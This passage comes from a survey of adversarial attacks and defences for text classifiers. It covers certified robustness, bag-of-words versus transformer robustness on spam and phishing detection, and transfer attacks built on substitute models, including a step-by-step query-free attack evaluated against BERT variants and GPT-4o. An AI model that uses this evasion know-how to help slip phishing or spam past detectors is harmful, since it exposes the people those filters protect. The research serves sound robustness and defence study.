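Suppose the constant is −0.5, and the attacker may replace "great" (weight 1.5) with "fine" (0.3) and "enjoyable" (1.0) with "pleasant" (0.6). All other words in the review have a weight of zero and no replacements. The original score is 2.0, and the lowest possible score is −0.5 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.4. The review therefore stays positive under every permitted combination, and two lookups are enough to prove it. A linear classifier's robustness to a given list of synonyms is easy to measure exactly, though the classifier may not be robust.

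Neural networks need an approximation of the worst-case score. Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which starts with the lowest and highest value that each coordinate of a word's vector can take across the permitted replacements. It then calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each value in the network. If even the worst score within the final bounds gives the right label, no permitted substitution can fool the network. The bounds may be too wide because they also cover vectors that belong to no word, and the excess can grow from layer to layer. The method can therefore fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

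The study compared a bag-of-words model, a CNN and an LSTM. Its bag-of-words model averages word vectors derived from GloVe and passes the average through a small neural network. This model ignores word order, but it uses embeddings and isn't linear, so its results don't carry over directly to logistic regression on word counts. The table shows each model's accuracy on 1,000 film reviews under a genetic attack and, in parentheses, the share of reviews it provably classifies correctly. Data augmentation adds randomly altered reviews to the training data, while robust training reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

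| Model | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 9.6% (0.8%) | 34.6% (3.5%) | 70.5% (68.9%) |
| CNN | 7.9% (0.1%) | 35.2% (0.3%) | 75.0% (74.2%) |
| LSTM | 6.9% (0.0%) | 33.0% (0.0%) | 64.7% (63.0%) |

The attack defeated all three models after ordinary training. The bag-of-words model did slightly better than the others, but the gap is too small to mean much. The training method mattered far more than the architecture. Robust training also lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, a bag-of-words model and a model with attention had almost the same accuracy under attack, at 40.5% and 40.3% after ordinary training and 75.0% and 73.7% after robust training.

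*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) couldn't get a usable guarantee from this method for BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers. *SAFER* (2020) avoids this problem by randomly replacing words with synonyms many times and averaging the model's answers. A small set of substitutions can shift this average only by a limited amount, so the prediction stays correct if the right label has a large enough lead. SAFER requires only the model's outputs, so it could also work for a word-count classifier. However, the random replacements can reduce ordinary accuracy. In the 2022 paper's comparison, SAFER's accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased.

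Jia and colleagues also considered a simpler way to make a model immune to synonyms, which is to treat every word and its neighbours as the same word. But neighbours have neighbours of their own, so this would put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The model would then lose many of the differences that sentiment analysis depends on.

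### Immunity to changes in word order

Rearranging the words of a text can't change the score from a bag-of-words classifier that counts single words, because every word count stays the same. The bag-of-words model that Jia and colleagues tested is also immune to reordering, because it averages word vectors and the average doesn't depend on their order. The immunity comes from ignoring word order and doesn't require a linear classifier.

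The price is that the classifier can't use word order when it matters. Compare these two sentences:

- The plot was good, not bad.
- The plot was bad, not good.

The two texts contain the same six words but mean opposite things. A classifier that uses only single-word features gives both the same score, so it must get one of them wrong, regardless of its weights or how much training data it has.

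Counting pairs of words would help distinguish the two sentences, since "not bad" occurs only in the first and "not good" only in the second. But then a change in word order can also change the score. The word-based logistic regression in the hate-speech study counted sequences of up to three words, so it was not immune to reordering either.

Immunity to word reordering also protects against very little. None of the six hate-speech edits works by rearranging words, and neither do good word attacks or TextFooler.

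### Comparisons with transformers in 2026

Recent comparisons mostly concern phishing and spam. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on the same collection of text messages and tested them on altered versions of 300 spam messages. Most of the edits resembled those in the hate-speech study. Visible character edits changed at most one character per word, and only in common spam words. BERT recognised 99.0% of the original messages, 94.1% of those with inserted spaces, 96.9% of those with inserted letters and 96.4% of those with replacements such as "0" for "o". A support vector machine and two tree-based models, all using bag-of-words features, fell below 20% under every edit.

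This gap is much larger than the one between the linear and neural detectors in the hate-speech study, probably largely because BERT splits an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces, some of which may still be informative, while a word-count classifier loses the whole word. BERT's advantage shrank when the attacker used homoglyphs (letters from other alphabets that look the same as the originals), which lowered BERT's accuracy to 41.3%.

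The test also covered only spam, which disadvantages a classifier that tends to label messages legitimate. On ordinary test data, the support vector machine missed 9.53% of spam but wrongly flagged only 0.28% of legitimate messages. Such a classifier will probably let a message through by default once an edit has removed the words it relies on.

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* found a similar gap between two tree-based models on TF-IDF features and two multilingual transformers. The strongest character edits reduced the tree-based models' F1 scores by 95% and 99%, and the transformers' by 15% and 23%. The score of a neural network that treats whole words as its units fell by 49%, so being neural wasn't enough to prevent a large drop. The transformers faced a different attack, which edited the words with the highest attention weights, because the general edits used on the other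 models had reduced the transformers' scores by less than 3%. The test data contained only about 71 malicious messages, and none of the models was linear.

*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* directly compares a linear classifier with a transformer. Logistic regression on TF-IDF features classified 64.00% of 275 altered emails correctly and DistilBERT 63.64%, a difference of one email. Both were more than 98% accurate on ordinary test data. The altered emails came from a 2023 study that used TextFooler, PWWS, DeepWordBug and BAE, so nobody had searched for edits that would fool these two classifiers in particular.

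The tie is weak evidence of how well either model detects altered phishing, because most of the errors were false alarms. Logistic regression flagged 78 of the 112 legitimate emails and DistilBERT flagged 85. They caught 87.1% and 90.8% of the 163 phishing emails, slightly more than the 85.0% and 89.0% they caught in a separate set of computer-generated phishing emails without these edits. The paper doesn't report results for the original versions of the 275 emails, so some of the drop from 98% may be due to the new source of emails rather than to the attacks.

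Other recent papers don't test word-count classifiers. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) tests its defence on a CNN, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) attacks a bidirectional LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. Among attacks that succeeded by changing one to three words, the LSTM was the most vulnerable and RoBERTa the least, but the order reversed among those that needed four or more.

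There seems to be no comparison from 2025 or 2026 of a carefully tuned linear word-count classifier and a transformer under the same adaptive attack. The phishing study comes closest, but its logistic regression used fixed settings, and the attack didn't adapt to either model.

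## Attacks built on one model and used on another

The altered phishing emails that logistic regression and DistilBERT had to classify came from attacks on other models. In a transfer attack, the attacker does this deliberately:

1. Collect texts similar to those the victim handles, with labels. If there are no labels, the attacker may be able to get them from the victim.
2. Train a substitute model on these texts.
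3. Attack the substitute until it errs, using any method, including one that reads gradients or attention weights.
4. Submit the altered text to the victim.

The victim model receives ordinary text, so it doesn't need the components the attack used. An attacker can run HotFlip on an LSTM and send the resulting text to a decision tree on word counts, even though the tree has no useful gradient. Any architecture-specific attack can be used against a bag-of-words classifier this way.

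Whether an attack built on one model fools another depends on how much the two models have in common. Suppose an attack on an LSTM changes "enjoyed" to "relished" in a positive review, and the target is a logistic regression with a weight of 1.2 for "enjoyed" and no entry for "relished". The score falls by 1.2, as it would if the attacker had read the weights. An attack that only reordered the words would not transfer to a classifier that counts single words.

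Transfer attacks also avoid defences that work by hiding information. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested SAFER, which combines a model's answers to many randomly altered copies of a text. On AG's News, the TextFooler attack succeeded 66.1% of the time when SAFER averaged the scores and 17.6% when it counted votes. They suspect that voting mainly deprives the attacker of informative scores. An attacker with a substitute model gets scores from that model instead, so voting would have to hinder a transfer attack in some other way.

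### Tokenization, architecture, embeddings and size

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021), Yuan, Zheng and colleagues studied what makes adversarial examples transfer. They trained 63 neural networks on each of two datasets, AG's News and short film reviews. Sixty were LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs and CNNs with one to six layers. These took words, characters or both as input, and the word-based ones started from random embeddings or one of three pretrained sets. The other three networks were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

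Each network was attacked with PWWS and with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, and both attacks could replace words only with WordNet synonyms of the same part of speech. For each network, 500 adversarial examples that had fooled it were then given to the others. The transfer rate is the share that the second network misclassifies, including any texts it would have misclassified without the attack.

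Some networks are easier to fool than others, whatever the source of the examples. To correct for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each network twice from different random starting points and measured transfer between the two copies. They then varied one factor at a time and recorded how far the transfer rate fell short of this baseline. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points.

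| What differs between the networks | News, PWWS | News, genetic | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embedding type | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but the factors matter much less under the genetic attack, where even a change of tokenization lowers the figure by at most five points. The effect of tokenization is also partly mixed with that of pretraining, because the networks that took both words and characters as input used pretrained ELMo embeddings.

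In PWWS attacks on news articles, examples made against word-based networks fooled other word-based networks 39% to 50% of the time, character-based networks about 22% of the time, and the BERT family about 17% of the time. Hate-speech detectors showed a similar divide between word-based and character-based models. This suggests that an attacker targeting a bag-of-words classifier would do better with a word-based substitute than a character-based one.

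One of the paper's examples shows why word-based networks share weaknesses. For a headline that began "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update", most networks relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", and of the eight replacements for "Storage", "depot" had the largest effect on most networks. Many word-based networks reacted identically to five of the replacements, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", presumably because none of the five was in their vocabulary. A word-count classifier would also treat unknown words alike. Models in the BERT family relied on more words, so changing a few had less effect.

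### Do examples made against transformers transfer best?

In *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of about 1.5 million adversarial examples for training systems to recognise which attack produced a text. They attacked only transformers, and one reason they give is that examples made against transformers transfer best to CNNs and LSTMs, "while the reverse is not true".

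They cite the defence benchmark by Li and colleagues for this claim, but that paper compares ways of protecting BERT and contains no transfer experiment. A later paper on the same dataset, *TCAB* by Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), omits the claim and justifies the choice by transformers' performance.

The claim probably comes from the TextFooler paper, in which Jin and colleagues wrote that examples made against BERT, the most accurate model, transferred better. The table lists the second model's accuracy in their tests on IMDB reviews, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

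| Examples made against | CNN's accuracy | LSTM's accuracy | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | – | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| LSTM | 74.9% | – | 87.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 85.1% | – |

BERT did resist examples made against the other two models. It was nearly as accurate on those made against the CNN as on ordinary reviews (90.9%). But the LSTM was a much better substitute than BERT for attacking the CNN, and the CNN and BERT were about equally good for attacking the LSTM. Results were also mixed on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where BERT was the better substitute for attacking one of two LSTM-based models and the worse one for the other.

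The larger study by Yuan and colleagues found much the same. These are the transfer rates on news articles under PWWS, averaged over all networks of each type.

| Examples made against | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

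Examples made against the BERT family fooled LSTMs about twice as often as examples made against LSTMs fooled the BERT family. The BERT family is about average as a source of examples, so the difference arises because it is hard to fool with examples made against other models. The best substitute for any network was another of the same type.

Two later papers confirm that adversarial examples made against BERT can substantially reduce the accuracy of older networks. In *LimeAttack* (2023), such examples reduced a CNN's accuracy on film reviews from 80.7% to 58.5% and an LSTM's from 78.0% to 58.4%. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), an LSTM correctly classified only 52.5% of the adversarial Yelp reviews made against BERT. Neither result shows that examples made against a different substitute model would have been less effective.

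There is also evidence of substantial transfer in the other direction. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) used an LSTM to find short phrases that cause errors when added to many texts. A BERT classifier labeled over 91% of the unaltered texts correctly, but adding the same phrases lowered its accuracy by 14% to 51%. Like good words in spam, these phrases work on many texts, and they may transfer better than synonyms chosen for a single text.

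### Several substitutes at once

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's type can attack several substitutes together. Yuan and colleagues averaged the substitutes' scores and looked for edits that fooled the average. They chose the substitutes with a genetic algorithm, which rated each set $S$ by

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\ \max_{s \in S,\ s \neq t}\ \min_{a \in A}\ r(s,t,a)$$

where $T$ is the pool of networks, $A$ contains the two attacks, and $r(s,t,a)$ is the transfer rate from substitute $s$ to network $t$ under attack $a$. Suppose examples from one substitute fool a given network 40% of the time under PWWS and 60% under the genetic attack, while those from another fool it 30% and 90% of the time. Each substitute counts by its weaker attack, so they score 40% and 30%, and the set scores 40% for this network. The overall rating is the average over the pool, so a set does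 well if every network has at least one substitute that works against it.

The algorithm starts with random sets, merges good ones, draws new sets from the merged list, and occasionally swaps in a network from outside. This tends to produce varied sets. For PWWS on news articles, the best set of four was an LSTM with ELMo embeddings, a bidirectional LSTM with GloVe, a CNN with fastText embeddings, and RoBERTa.

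Attacks built on a set of substitute models transferred better than attacks built on a single one. The sets chosen by the algorithm usually worked better than those chosen by a senior researcher, especially when the sets were small. In some cases, attacks built on the algorithm's sets even transferred better than the average attack between two copies of the same network. Using more than six substitutes helped little.

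Yuan and colleagues then used a set of six networks to produce a list of word replacements. They tried every permitted replacement in the training texts and recorded how much it lowered the score of the right class and raised the scores of the others. They averaged these changes to rank the replacements for each class. An attacker can then alter a new text without querying the victim, by applying the highest-ranked replacements to at most 30% of the words. In one news item about tax cuts, changing "keep" to "preserve" and "President" to "Chairman" fooled all 63 networks.

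### Word counts against neural networks

None of these 63 victim models was a bag-of-words classifier. In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow found that adversarial examples often transferred among neural networks and four simpler kinds of model: logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. But the inputs were images of handwritten digits, and every model received the same pixels. Text models can differ in how they divide up the input, and this difference mattered most among the 63 networks.

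One experiment by Yuan and colleagues comes close to testing transfer from a bag-of-words classifier to neural networks. They made a second list of replacements without any network, using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a class occur together than they would by chance. For a text of class $z$, the priority of replacing $w$ with $\hat{w}$ is

$$h = \big[\mathrm{PMI}(w,z) - \mathrm{PMI}(\hat{w},z)\big] + \sum_{z' \neq z}\big[\mathrm{PMI}(\hat{w},z') - \mathrm{PMI}(w,z')\big]$$

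In its usual form, PMI is the logarithm of $p(w \mid z)/p(w)$. For a positive review, the terms for $w$ then combine into

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,+) - \mathrm{PMI}(w,-) = \log\frac{p(w \mid +)}{p(w \mid -)}$$

which is the weight of $w$ in a naive Bayes classifier. The priority $h$ is therefore the weight of the old word minus the weight of the new one, or the amount by which the swap lowers the naive Bayes score. HotFlip's formula gives the same result for a linear classifier. The definition of PMI printed in the paper omits the logarithm, so the match may not be exact, but the replacements come from the same counts that naive Bayes uses.

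The table compares both lists with attacks that query the victim model. PWWS used an average of 176 queries per news article and 98 per film review, and the genetic attack used 381 and 131. The columns for all networks give the average success rate across the 63 networks.

| Attack | News, all networks | News, BERT | Film reviews, all networks | Film reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements from word counts | 39.6% | 19.7% | 79.0% | 45.1% |
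| Replacements from six networks | 69.0% | 33.0% | 87.7% | 58.3% |
| PWWS | 69.1% | 33.2% | 92.0% | 78.5% |
| Genetic attack | 82.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

Word counts alone were thus enough to fool most of the networks on film reviews, which suggests that these networks relied heavily on the same associations between words and classes as a naive Bayes classifier. The networks contributed much more on news articles, and BERT was again the hardest to fool. Some of the successes are questionable. For example, one listed replacement for positive reviews changes "average" to "mediocre", which makes the opinion more negative.

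Attacks built on neural networks could plausibly transfer to word-count classifiers too. Yuan and colleagues found that the words in the networks' list differed considerably in PMI from the synonyms that replaced them, so many of these swaps would probably also lower a naive Bayes score. The phishing experiment can't confirm this, because it had no results for the original emails.

### An attack from unlabelled texts

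Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, assume that the attacker has only the texts to be altered. The attacker doesn't know their labels, can't query the victim, and has none of its training data. Their attack, VDBA, creates its own labels:

1. Turn each text into a vector with a pretrained language model, T5.
2. Sort the vectors into two clusters and train a substitute to tell them apart.
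3. Split each cluster in two again and train a further substitute on each split. With three rounds, the paper counts eight substitutes, though one, two and four would make seven.
4. Attack every substitute with five methods: BAE, TextBugger, HotFlip, a particle swarm search and a 2016 gradient attack by Papernot and colleagues.
5. Discard results that are too different from the original or barely change the substitute's confidence. Submit the one with the best combination of similarity and change in confidence.

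Two of the five methods need gradients, which the attacker computes on the substitute models. The victim could therefore be a bag-of-words classifier, although the experiments used only transformers.

The attack assumes that moving a text out of its cluster will also change the victim's label. This may work on an emotion classifier if the clusters separate happy texts from angry ones, but it probably won't if they separate long texts from short ones. Wang and colleagues found that success depended on the subject. Their attacks on sentiment texts succeeded 45.03% of the time against a RoBERTa model trained on the same kind of data, but only 19.37% of the time against one trained to classify questions.

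The main tests used SST5, which grades film reviews on a five-point scale, and Emotion, which labels texts with one of six emotions. The attacker had all the test texts, 2,210 for SST5 and 2,000 for Emotion.

| Victim | SST5 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 52.08% | 43.15% |
| RoBERTa | 45.03% | 42.05% |
| GPT-4o | 35.37% | 27.65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.91% | 29.30% |
| Qwen2 | 45.99% | 36.35% |

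On DistilBERT and RoBERTa, VDBA succeeded more often than eight attacks that had access to the victim model. But those attacks could make at most 35 queries per text, and the genetic attack in the table above used several times that many.

The results for GPT-4o are surprisingly high, since simple edits made without feedback had almost never fooled it in the tests by Sultana and colleagues. VDBA's substitutes may have helped it find better edits. The tasks were also easier to attack, because a small change in tone can move a review from "positive" to "very positive", and any change of label counts as a success. The attack succeeded 85.68% of the time against a RoBERTa model with 28 emotion labels.

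VDBA also assumes that the correct label stays the same if the similarity score is at least 0.85. Human ratings of earlier synonym attacks suggest that such a check misses many changes in meaning.

Wang and colleagues prove that using more substitutes makes it more likely that at least one of the resulting texts fools the victim. But an attacker who can't query the victim doesn't know which text that is, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the submitted text will work. In practice, more rounds of clustering raised the success rate but made the altered texts less similar to the originals.

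With only five texts, the attack still succeeded between 27.35% and 45.27% of the time, depending on the dataset and victim. When the attacker had only one text, Wang and colleagues trained the substitutes on public datasets with similar content, and success ranged from 30.15% to 50.36%. The attack barely needed the pretrained model in its first step. Replacing T5's vectors with one-hot vectors, which contain no learned information about meaning, lowered the success rate by only about 1.5%.
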